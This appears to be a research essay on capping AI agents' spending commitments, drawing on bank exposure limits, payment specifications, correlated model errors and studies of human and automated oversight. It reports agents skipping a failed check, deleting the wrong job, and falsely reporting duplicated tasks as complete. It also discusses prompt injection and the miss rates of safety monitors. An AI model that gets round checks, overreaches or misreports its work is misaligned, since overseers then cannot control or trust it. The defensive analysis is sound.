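EMVCo, which manages global specifications for card payments, reached a similar conclusion in a draft framework for payments by agents, published in September 2026. Cumulative budgets may require a shared "state", a record that persists across the companies involved in a payment (EMVCo, 2026). A digital signature can prove that a user authorised $300 a month, but it can't show how much of that is left.

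PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first purchase is for $70, and the next two may also be within the limit, but a fourth could exceed it. Suppose the later purchases cost $80, $90 and $70. The third brings the total to $240 and the fourth brings it to $310, which is over the limit even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

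EMVCo's answer is "Intent Services", which would let companies register what a consumer has authorised and look it up before, during and after a payment. The draft covers consumers who let agents pay by card, so it may not help a company that gives agents its own bank account. It is also not yet binding, as EMVCo took comments until 30 September and described the framework as a basis for possible specifications.

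In some smaller systems, one party already tracks the total. In MPCP's *SignedBudgetAuthorization (SBA)*, part of a specification for agent payments, a "session authority" tracks cumulative spending and approves only payments that fit within the remaining budget. A separate verifier then checks that the current payment is not too large. Because the verifier doesn't look at earlier payments, it is easy to run in many places at once, but it can't catch errors in the session authority's running total.

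A budget that a user has signed may also go unenforced for a time. FariGate, whose software checks agents' payments against AP2 mandates, records budget and recurrence conditions as evidence but lists enforcing them across payments as future work. The record does not stop a payment that exceeds the budget, though it helps in a dispute afterwards.

### A separate cap for each payee

Coding agents can now open a Cloudflare account, buy a domain name and put a website online for their users, through a system Cloudflare designed with the payments company Stripe. Cloudflare (2026) worries that an agent might buy dozens of domains and leave its user with a huge bill. Stripe therefore sets a default cap of $100 a month on an agent's spending with any one provider.

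This cap adds together different purchases from the same provider, such as domains and a hosting subscription. If domains cost $10 each, the agent can buy ten a month from Cloudflare. But the cap does not add up spending across providers, so an agent that uses ten providers could spend $1,000 a month within the default limits.

Large-exposure limits on banks also leave the total across unconnected borrowers uncapped, but this matters less because those borrowers rarely all fail at once. An agent's purchases cost the principal money every time, so ten $100 payments to unrelated providers always cost $1,000. A cap on each payee is therefore a poor substitute for a cap on the total.

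Dakota offers payment services for agents, and its customers sign mandates that can list up to 32 payees. If a mandate has no overall ceiling, each payee has a separate budget, according to Dakota's *Amend a mandate*. Such a mandate with 32 payees at $10,000 a month each would allow $320,000 a month in total.

Adding one payee to such a mandate would raise the total by $10,000, although nobody had approved a higher total. Dakota prevents this by refusing to add a payee unless the mandate has an overall ceiling on spending or on the number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Customers can always remove a payee.

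A limit on the number of payments an agent can make protects the principal less than a limit on the total amount, unless there is also a limit on the size of each payment. Twenty payments could add up to $200 or $200,000.

Dakota also had to fix a flaw that could accidentally give agents a fresh budget. Customers used to be able to change a limit only by cancelling the mandate and creating another, which counted spending from zero. Suppose an agent had spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit, and its principal wanted to raise the limit to $20,000. The new mandate would have let the agent spend another $20,000, for a total of $29,000 that month. Dakota now lets customers amend the mandate, which carries the $9,000 forward and leaves $11,000 to spend.

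The rule also applies when the principal lowers the limit. If it drops to $5,000 after the agent has spent $9,000, the agent can't spend anything more that month. Dakota suggests warning users about this, since someone who lowers a limit may not realise that it will stop all payments. These rules are in an early-access version, so few customers may have used them yet.

### Several agents with one principal

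A principal that uses several agents can also exceed the total it had in mind. If a company gives each of five agents a card with a $1,000 monthly limit, together they can spend $5,000 a month. Visa's scheme binds each payment credential to one agent, which makes the credential harder for anyone else to use. Users can set dollar limits, restrict the agent to certain categories of merchant, or ask for approval prompts, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. But a dollar limit on one agent's credential would not by itself cover a second agent with its own credential.

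Agents can create the same problem by handing work to other agents. AP2's specification mentions the possibility that one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another, but leaves this outside its scope.

A small tool called spendveto does add agents together. An agent with a wallet can give another agent a capped budget, and that agent can do the same for a third. Each agent's spending counts against its own cap and against the cap of every agent above it. If *D*(*a*) is agent *a* together with all the agents below it, *x*(*b*) is what agent *b* has spent, and *C*(*a*) is the cap on agent *a*, the rule is

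$$\sum_{b \in D(a)} x(b) \le C(a)$$

Suppose an agent with a cap of $100 gives two others a cap of $70 each. If one of them spends $70, the other can spend only $30, even though its own cap is $70. The formula has the same form as the one for connected borrowers, except that it tracks how the budget passes from one agent to the next instead of how financial trouble spreads between borrowers.

This prevents a team of agents from outspending the top-level budget, however many helpers they create. It would not cover two teams that the same principal set up separately. It also depends on each agent's own software making the check before it pays.

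Another approach is to add up spending by task. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates* describes a software project that keeps a ledger of costs and refuses any payment that would push a task's total above its cap. The cap could cover several agents if they all worked on the task and used the same ledger. But two tasks with the same purpose, such as booking a venue and hiring a caterer for one event, would have separate caps.

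A card company has to know which agents act for the same consumer before it can add up their spending. EMVCo may develop ways to identify the agent in a payment and to signal that the agent is acting for a consumer, but it has not yet proposed adding up the spending of all the agents that act for the same consumer.

### Payments are not the only commitments

An agent can commit its principal to a debt before any money is paid. Suppose it signs a twelve-month contract at $90 a month. The principal owes $1,080 from the first day, but a budget that tracks only payments shows $90 in the first month. If the budget is $1,000, the overcommitment may go unnoticed until the last payment fails.

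A budget can also overstate what an agent has spent. AP2 adds each approved payment to the running total, but its budget rule has no step for subtracting refunds. An agent that pays a $200 hotel deposit and gets it back would still have used $200 of its budget.

A draft on the IETF's website, IETF (2026), proposes a way for an agent to prove that it has limited authority to spend money, use metered services or commit other limited resources. A principal could then cap an agent's computing hours as well as its spending, but to add the two together, someone would have to put a price on an hour of computing.

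### What each method would count

Suppose a company wants to approve anything that takes the cost of an event above $250. It has two agents working on the event. The first pays a hotel $90 for a room, a caterer $80 and a printer $50. The second pays the same hotel $60 for bedrooms. The hotel owns the caterer, but neither agent knows this. The largest total depends on what the company adds together:

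| Payments added together | Largest total | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | $90 | AP2's amount range |
| Those to one payee | $150 | Stripe's default cap, over a month |
| Those by one agent | $220 | An AP2 budget, if each agent has one mandate |
| Those to payees with the same owner | $230 | None of these systems |
| Those by both agents | $280 | spendveto, if both agents draw on one budget |

The company would find out that its agents had gone over $250 only if it used the last method. That method counts every payment, whoever receives it, so nobody needs to know that the hotel owns the caterer.

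Ownership matters more where the cap applies to each payee. If the company capped each payee at $160, the hotel's $150 and the caterer's $80 would both be allowed, though their common owner would receive $230. A seller with several companies could collect several times the cap this way, much as a business could once have split itself up to borrow more. Neither AP2's payee list nor Dakota's provides for grouping companies with the same owner. Card issuers and large companies may have private rules that do.

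Developers could add such a rule to AP2, which lets them define new conditions if they specify how to test them. They would need to get ownership data elsewhere, because AP2 identifies a merchant only by a code, a name and sometimes a website. AP2 also requires the checks to run in ordinary, predictable code, not in a language model. A test for majority ownership would be easy to write this way, but a test for economic dependence, which banks often leave to a loan officer's judgement, would be much harder.

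## Which relations should count when an agent's commitments are capped?

Which of an agent's commitments should be counted together depends on which risks the principal wants to limit. The Basel Committee connects borrowers because the sudden failure of one would very likely bring down the others. A principal who lets an agent buy things also faces the risk that the company will cancel the project the purchases are for, or that the agent will misread its instructions and buy the wrong things from financially sound sellers.

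In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) come closest to applying this idea to agents. They work for the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They argue that nobody can reliably predict the rare failures that matter most when many agents work at once, so it is better to "define the adverse states" and measure how exposed the agents are to each.

The same approach gives a rule for caps. The rule is only a proposal, modelled on the bank limit, and has no official standing: for each event that the principal fears, the commitments that the principal would lose or regret together must not exceed the cap. If *ℓ*(*c*, *s*) is what the principal would lose on commitment *c* if event *s* happened, and *C* is the cap, then for every feared event *s*

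$$\sum_{c} \ell(c,s) \le C$$

In the bank version, the event is always trouble at some party, and the loss is the bank's whole exposure to everyone the trouble reaches. The agent version also covers regret, because a purchase can be wasted even when the seller delivers. For example, a caterer may deliver 200 meals for a conference that nobody attends.

Like the bank limit, the rule ignores how likely the event is. The principal therefore has to exclude events that would spoil every commitment no matter what the agent did, such as the principal's own bankruptcy. Otherwise all commitments would always form one group.

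Listing the events is harder than adding up the losses. Nagaraj and Lee describe a technique from banking called reverse stress testing, which starts from a disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. A principal with a cap of $10,000 could likewise look for any single event that would spoil more than $10,000 of the agent's commitments.

### Six purchases and four totals

Suppose a company sets a cap of $10,000, and its agent has made six purchases, all paid for in advance:

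| Seller | Purchase | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| P | Software | $4,000 |
| Q, a subsidiary of P | Support for the software | $3,500 |
| R, which depends economically on P | Hosting | $3,000 |
| A hotel | Venue for a conference | $4,500 |
| A caterer | Meals for the conference | $4,000 |
| A travel agency | Travel to the conference | $2,500 |

No single purchase comes near the cap. What the company finds when it adds them up depends on the relation it counts:

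| Relation | Purchases added together | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Control | P, Q | $7,500 |
| Control and dependence | P, Q, R | $10,500 |
| Same conference | Venue, meals, travel | $11,000 |
| Same budget | All six | $21,500 |

If the company counts only control, the agent is within its cap. If it also counts dependence, the agent is $500 over. Counting the conference puts the agent $1,000 over, and counting the shared budget brings the total to more than twice the cap.

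### Related sellers

The case for grouping related sellers is strongest when the principal pays in advance. If P runs into trouble, it may take cash out of Q, which is what the EBA expects of a failing parent. Q might then stop answering support calls that the company has already paid for. R may also close because it can't survive without P. The company would then have lost $10,500 through one failure. P doesn't depend on R, so if R failed first, the company would lose only the $3,000 for hosting.

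Grouping sellers by owner also denies a seller with several companies several caps, and ownership is a fact that someone can look up.

But many purchases involve little credit risk. If the company paid P, Q and R monthly instead of a year ahead, it would have at most one month's money with them, or $875. If P failed, the company would lose no more than that, though it would also have to find new suppliers. A buyer who pays as it goes can usually stop paying, whereas a bank has already handed over the whole loan and is waiting to get it back.

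The banking tests also miss links between the agent's purchases. If an independent firm with many other customers sold the support instead of Q, that firm would survive P's failure, but its support would be worthless because the software would no longer work. Control and dependence are relations between sellers' finances, so neither test would connect the two purchases. They also wouldn't connect the conference purchases, because the hotel, the caterer and the travel agency have no dealings with one another.

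### A shared budget or supplier

If all purchases from a shared budget count together, nobody has to work out why two of them are related. This is also the strictest of the definitions, at least for money, because no group of those purchases can cost more than the total.

The definition has to cover any helpers an agent creates. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' payments, covers them in much the same way as spendveto, by taking each helper's spending out of its parent's budget. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, is looser. It caps each digital token that an agent hands to a helper but leaves other software to track the running total. If an agent handed out a thousand tokens of 50 cents each, every token would pass the check, and the helpers could spend $500.

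A cap on an agent's total commitments also needs a time period over which to count them. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose a rolling period for agents that deal with customers, along with a limit on each action.

A budget's weakness is that it treats six unrelated purchases the same as six that depend on one conference. The company might be willing to spend $25,000 but not to lose more than $10,000 from a single event. A total cap of $10,000 would block purchases it wants, while a total cap of $25,000 would let the agent put all the money into the conference. A principal could instead set two limits, a $25,000 budget and a $10,000 cap on the loss from each event it fears. The bank limit resembles the second, since it caps the loss from one failure rather than total lending.

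Sellers can also share a supplier that the principal has never heard of. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, describes how an outage in one region of a cloud provider could take a large share of agents offline at once. An insurer might then face claims from many customers who have nothing else in common. In the example, P's software and the caterer's ordering system might run in the same data centre. But if the data centre failed for an afternoon, the company would lose much less than $8,000, which is why the rule counts the loss from each event instead of the price of each purchase.

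### Shared effects

If the company cancels the conference, it loses $11,000 on three sellers who could all have delivered. The cancellation looks like a common cause, and bank rules mostly leave those out, but the European Commission does connect borrowers who share their only source of repayment, like the two companies that depend on one bridge's tolls for income. The conference is much more like the bridge than like a region, because cancelling it makes the venue, the meals and the travel useless together, while a regional slump ruins only some firms.

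The practical objection to counting common causes is also weaker for AI agents than for banks. The objection is that a local bank would have to stop lending to most of its customers, but a company that groups its agent's purchases by project only has to keep track of its projects. The American direct-benefit test works similarly, attributing a loan to the business that uses the money.

Counting by event also shows what would bring the agent back within its cap. If the hotel agreed to refund half its price on cancellation, the loss would be $2,250 lower, at $8,750, even though the agent's purchases would be the same.

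It is hard to say where a purchase's effects end, however. All six purchases affect the same company, and perhaps the same office manager. If that were enough to connect them, the cap would become a limit on total spending. Naming a specific event avoids this, because cancelling the conference would spoil three of the purchases but not affect the software. But someone then has to know what each purchase is for. If the agent filed the travel under "sales visits", the recorded conference total would drop to $8,500 and the company would believe it was within the cap.

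The two groups can also merge. If the company sells its conference tickets through P's software, P's failure might force the company to cancel the conference and lose all $21,500.

AI researchers have tried to measure an agent's effects without first listing what might go wrong. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a measure for agents that learn by trial and error. It compares the situations an agent can still reach after acting with those it could reach from a baseline, such as what would have happened had it done nothing. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole, and that loss counts as a side effect. A simpler measure checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, but the researchers found that once the agent has done one thing it can't reverse, further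 damage adds nothing to the penalty.

Researchers later broadened the idea from situations to goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces this step to 2020 work on "attainable utility preservation", which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The reasoning is that an action that greatly affects many goals probably affects the one people care about. The 2026 paper's method lets designers score actions in other ways and adjusts the penalty's strictness while the agent works.

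The baseline is the part of this research that is useful for a cap. A non-refundable booking for 3 June costs the company $4,500 and may also prevent it from holding the conference on a better date, but a payment record shows only the money. Even looking something up can remove an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies cases in which an agent reads something and can then no longer make a change it needs, while earlier tests treated a read as at worst a wasted step. These measures don't replace the event rule, because they give one score for all the options an agent has closed off, much like a total budget, and don't show which losses would happen together.

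### Harm that is not money

The bank limit works partly because loans, losses and capital are all amounts of money. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an agent may leak customer records or break a law, and that there is no defensible rate for converting a leaked record into dollars. They argue that anyone who sets such a rate "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

Aldridge and Krawciw would accept that drawback. They want institutions to score the severity of acts such as suspending an account, and to put those scores under the same ceilings as money. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses separate ceilings, including one for the total reach of an agent's actions, one for irreversible effects and one for computing cost.

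The choice between a single cap and separate ceilings for each kind of harm matters when an agent has used little of its allowance. Suppose a company counts each wrongly suspended account as $500. Under a single cap of $10,000, an agent that has spent nothing could wrongly suspend 20 accounts. Separate ceilings of $10,000 and five accounts would stop it at five, but would also let one mistake use up both ceilings. Separate ceilings seem safer where the principal would not accept more wrongful suspensions in exchange for any amount of money. The event rule can then apply to each kind of harm separately, so that no single event costs more than $10,000 or wrongly suspends more than five accounts.

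Some harm comes only from a combination of actions, so adding up the harm from each action misses it. In Muruaga's example, an agent is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. Each action is harmless alone, but together they can leak the documents. Muruaga's system therefore keeps a list of forbidden combinations and checks each request against what the agent has already done. In one set of tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The share of attempts that got data out fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas tested. The share of proper tasks the agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The system catches only combinations that someone has thought to forbid, just as the event rule covers only the events on the principal's list.

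### Acts that nobody can undo

A bank that loses a fifth of its capital can earn it back, but an agent can't take back a deleted file or a sent email, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes. A cap is a weak defence against such acts, even one as low as one deleted database a month, because the first act may do all the damage.

Nagaraj and Lee make this point formally. In their model, an institution can't bring the risk within an acceptable limit by detecting a catastrophic act afterwards or by getting better at reversing other acts, however much it spends on them. It has to make the catastrophic act impossible for the agent. The proof assumes that human review can't stop the act in time, and they concede that the result weakens if review sometimes can. That concession is large because a company can often require an agent to wait for approval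 before it deletes anything.

A principal would first need to know which acts are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) is about a way to sort agents' actions into classes by reversibility. A refundable hotel booking and a deleted database would presumably fall into different classes, and a cap suits only the booking.

Agents don't seem to make this distinction reliably on their own. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested what agents do when a fault leaves it unclear whether an action went through. They often repeated the action. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with at least one duplicate action, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The agents were no more careful about repeating emails and comments, which they couldn't withdraw.

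The agent's own account of its spending is therefore a poor basis for the total counted against a cap. If it booked the venue twice without noticing, its notes would show $11,000 for the conference when the company had committed $15,500. The company should calculate the total from payment and booking records.

### When the agent is the common cause

All six purchases also share the agent that made them. If it got the date of the conference wrong, the company could lose the $11,000. If an attacker hid instructions on a web page and the agent followed them from the start, all $21,500 might be wasted, and no link between the sellers would explain the loss.

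Banking has a parallel in conduits that depend on one bank for liquidity, where the bank itself links the borrowers. In other cases a bank may disregard its own insolvency, but a principal cannot justify disregarding its agent's failure, because the principal will still be there to pay the bills.

The total of an agent's commitments is the principal's exposure to that agent, which is a better reason for a shared budget than tidiness. If the company fears that the agent could go wrong in everything it does, and can't afford to lose more than $10,000, it should cap the total at $10,000 and doesn't need to consider groups.

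Most mistakes are narrower than that, however, and a person can also cut the link by checking a purchase. Once the company has confirmed that it wanted P's software on those terms, it no longer depends on the agent's judgement for that $4,000, though it could still lose the money if P failed. So the exposure to the agent is the total of the commitments nobody has checked. That total is $11,000 if the company has checked the purchases from P, Q and R, and $6,500 if it has also checked the venue.

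### Are several agents on one model a single risk?

Dividing the work among several agents may not reduce this exposure if they all run on the same language model, the AI system that interprets their instructions and chooses their actions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that such agents can fail at the same time on the same inputs, even without influencing one another. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models with a common training history can also share blind spots, as can agents that receive the same prompt. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 agents that build investment portfolios by different methods, and raises the possibility that a shared model turns them into "a single hidden bet".

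Agents that share a model are clearly one risk when something goes wrong with the model itself. Suppose five agents each commit $2,000 a day, and the model's provider releases an update that makes them all misread contracts. If the company notices after two days, it has $20,000 of bad commitments, although no agent accounts for more than $4,000. This is why Aldridge and Krawciw would also monitor the total across agents that share a model. Nagaraj and Lee would give such a group no credit for diversification and add up the agents' worst losses in full. Their numbers are illustrative and show how a shared fault would behave under their assumptions, not how large it would be in practice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the three leading providers' combined market share at 80%, but notes that each runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways.

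Ordinary mistakes are harder to judge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, whoever made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

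Those percentages can mislead, because they start from questions that the models have already got wrong. To apply anything like the banking test, a principal needs to know how likely a second model is to be wrong if the first is. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false one. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, then

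$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

This is the formula for the joint default of two borrowers, extended to borrowers with different chances of default. With one of the two methods they used to read the models' internal signals, the average correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, the formula gives:

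| Pair of models | Both accept the same false claim | Second accepts it if the first does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4% | 20% |
| Different families (*r* = 0.26) | 8.2% | 41% |
| Same family (*r* = 0.36) | 9.8% | 49% |
| Identical errors (*r* = 1) | 20% | 100% |

Neither 41% nor 49% is high enough to make two models a single risk under the Basel standard of "very likely", but both are far from what independent models would show. Switching to another model family lowered measured shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other, because shared errors depend on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation.

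The correlation also varies widely with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, including the now old GPT-4o, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. If that holds elsewhere, buying from several providers will protect a principal less as the models improve.

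A second opinion may still be worth having. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents using 23 models write the same program in three programming languages. They then ran a million test cases on the 48 versions that passed a first screening. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if errors were independent. Many versions shared a single geometrical mistake, which appeared across languages and coding tools. Yet voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

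The Colombian test doesn't contradict this, because it compares the vote with the best single model, while Ron and colleagues compare it with the average program. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. More than half of Ron and colleagues' programs never failed, so choosing one of those would have beaten the average vote there too. Voting helps a principal who doesn't know which agent is best. The vote shouldn't count as many separate opinions, though. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

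Nearly all this evidence comes from models that answered the same question. An agent that buys software and one that books a conference seldom face the same question, so their everyday mistakes need not coincide even if they share a model. It therefore seems reasonable to count agents on one model as a single risk when they do the same task, or when the concern is a bad update or an attack that works against that model, and to count them separately otherwise. An agent that checks another's purchases is doing much the same task, so its approval, unlike a person's, shouldn't remove those purchases from the unchecked total.

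Running agents on different models doesn't help if the agents rely on one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with no model in common can still go wrong together if they defer to each other more under stress. In the simplest case, this happens even without stress. If the agent that books the venue has the wrong date and passes it to the agents that order the meals and the travel, the company loses $11,000, even if all three run on different models.

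## Who should decide what is related, and when should the agent ask?

An agent should not make the final decision about which of its own commitments are related. Each link it finds brings it closer to the cap, where it must stop and ask, so it can finish its task faster by finding fewer links. Banks have a similar conflict of interest when they group their own borrowers, and supervisors check their work.

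But the agent usually knows most about each purchase. A sensible division of work would have the principal set the cap and name the events it fears, the agent record what each purchase is for, and separate software add up the amounts. The agent could add links between purchases, but only someone else could remove them.

### Grouping by the agent

Agents sometimes try to get around limits. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its agents. After a software release failed a check, one agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another, told to cancel a user's job, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An agent that identified sellers by similar names might merge two unrelated firms or miss a subsidiary with a different name. The examples were selected, so they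 don't show how often such incidents happen.

Models can also be inconsistent when they classify tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation of rules that blocked one kind of consequence, the model missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% that it should have let through. When it sorted ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels across runs.

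Neither Yan nor Anthropic tested whether models can trace who owns a company. A principal should test this on its own suppliers, or have ordinary software look up each seller in a company register. With the software, it would need a model mainly for facts that no register contains, such as whether R could survive without P.

### Grouping by separate software

Anthropic uses a second model to check what its programming agent, Claude Code, is about to do. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones from real sessions. A quick first filter missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

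In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A checker could make the same mistake if a company had approved "the conference" but nobody had approved an amount.

A checker also needs a record of what the agent has already done. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoices into a file and then asks to send the auditor that file, a request that looks harmless on its own. The paper's monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when it had no running record of those steps. Likewise, a checker that is shown only a $2,500 travel booking has no basis for stopping it.

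When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out forbidden acts in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52. It also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, 100 of 120, down from 104. The agents ran on small models, so the figures may not hold for today's strongest ones.

### Grouping by the principal

The principal knows best what it fears, but people find it hard to make decisions in advance. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. One group approved or refused each action. A second decided only on actions that a model had flagged. A third began by writing rules for four kinds of consequence, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

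The rule-writers blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they mostly approved when asked. For example, 61% of the rule-writers who were asked about an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy approved it, compared with 35% in the other group. No real money was at stake, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison is not fully random. Still, the results suggest that a principal should set a numerical cap where it can, because a rule to "ask about spending" leaves open even the small purchases that a cap would settle in advance.

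### How closely to look at each seller

Banks must investigate a borrower's dependencies when their exposure to it reaches a fifth of their limit. A fifth of the company's $10,000 cap is $2,000, and all six purchases in the example are larger than that. The agent would have to find out who owns each seller and whom it depends on, and the company would need to keep a running total for each seller. This work is limited, because a $25,000 budget can pay $2,000 or more to at most twelve sellers.

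The threshold can miss more related spending by agents than related lending by banks, because an agent can easily make hundreds of small purchases. Twenty sellers with the same hidden owner could receive $1,000 each without any investigation. So the company should use the threshold only to decide when to research ownership and dependence, which takes a lot of effort. Recording a purchase's purpose takes almost none, so the agent should do it every time.

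### Purchases nobody can identify

A company could pool all purchases whose seller or purpose is missing from its records, as a bank pools exposures under an "unknown client". If the agent paid $3,500 to each of three online sellers it couldn't identify, the pool would reach $10,500, exceeding the $10,000 limit, and the agent would have to ask. The Basel Committee exempts holdings below 1% of the limit, which would be $100 here. If the company adopted this exemption, it would need to check that the agent wasn't splitting purchases to stay below that amount.

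A separate pool can also hide a link. If the agent left the purpose of the travel blank, the pool would hold $2,500 and the recorded conference total would be $8,500, both within the cap. Adding the pool to every group would be safer, because it brings the conference total back to $11,000. This is stricter than the bank rule, but it gives the agent a reason to fill in the purpose.

The drawback is more interruptions when records are poor. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built gives a separate "unknown" verdict when evidence is missing, and they set it to block those actions too. When they withheld part of the record, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks, compared with at least 83% when the record was complete. The pool is less strict because it lets unidentified purchases through until their total is too large. The pool should hold only purchases that lack a basic fact, not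 every purchase that might have a hidden link.

### Who may remove a link

A bank that wants to treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate has to convince its supervisor. For an agent, the records could link purchases with the same owner or project by default, and the company, or software it keeps separate from the agent, would decide on exceptions.

Suppose a third party holds the $3,500 for Q's support in escrow and pays Q only as Q delivers. P's failure would then cost the company at most $7,000 instead of $10,500. The agent could submit the escrow contract as evidence, but its own assurance that the money is safe should not count. The records would have to include the contract's end date, because the exception should end with the contract. Someone would have to decide on each exception, which may delay a purchase, but one decision can cover the whole contract.

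The software should not infer exceptions from repeated approvals. A company that has approved five purchases from Q has not agreed that P and Q are separate risks. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

### Combining purchases on the facts

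A principal needs a power like the one American regulators have to combine items based on the facts of each case, because its list of feared events will never be complete. Suppose the agent has booked the venue and meals for a conference and paid $2,000 for banners, which it filed under "advertising". Someone in the office notices that the banners carry the conference date. The company should be able to add their cost to the conference total, bringing it to $10,500, and the agent should not be able to reverse this.

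For this to work, the company must keep searchable records of sellers, purposes, dates and refund terms, and someone must read them. Reading the records is most of the work. The company could reduce it by looking first at groups just below the cap, as some bank supervisors do. An agent doesn't need a bank's right to a hearing or an appeal, but it should report any half-finished task that the decision would interrupt.

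### Links that appear after the purchase

Suppose R was independent when the agent bought its hosting, and P took it over a month later. The company's possible loss from P's failure has risen from $7,500 to $10,500, although the agent has bought nothing new. If the company treated this like a "nonconforming" loan under the American rules, the agent would not have to cancel the hosting at a loss. It would report the change in its next regular report, get approval before buying anything more from P's group, and not let any of the group's contracts renew automatically. The company would have to record when each link arose and recheck who owns the sellers from time to time.

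The milder treatment should cover only links that arise later, not existing links that the agent finds later. Otherwise the agent could avoid questions by not searching until it had paid.

Stopping halfway through a project can waste the money already spent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lets a national bank finish funding a project under a renewed commitment if this protects the bank's position and enables the borrower to complete it. The extra money must stay within the unused part of the original commitment. A company could likewise approve the whole conference at $11,000 and let the agent finish it. Without a fixed amount, an agent could justify almost any overspending as a way to rescue money already spent.

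### How often the agent would ask

The more purchases the company counts as related, the more often the agent has to ask. If the agent buys the software, support, hosting, venue, meals and travel in that order, the $10,000 cap leads to these questions:

| Purchases counted together | Purchases that trigger a question |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Those from sellers with the same owner | None |
| Those that one feared event would spoil | Hosting, travel |
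| All | Hosting, venue, meals, travel |

In the first two rows, the cap has no effect, even though cancelling the conference would cost the company $11,000. In the last row, the agent asks about every purchase after the second unless the company raises the cap.

A user can manage four questions, but an agent that makes hundreds of purchases could ask hundreds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers judge agents mainly by speed and accuracy and neglect what human overseers need. Users who keep approving requests to get on with their work eventually stop reading them.

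Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone proves little. Better evidence comes from an experiment that replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was defending its decision to make the automatic checker the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people spending their own money would probably be more careful.

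Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue could make more questions less safe. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first but tires after *C* requests. After *n* requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(n) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\,n - C)\bigr)$$

With *C* = 25, the chance falls to 60% after 45 requests and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% and the rest went ahead automatically.

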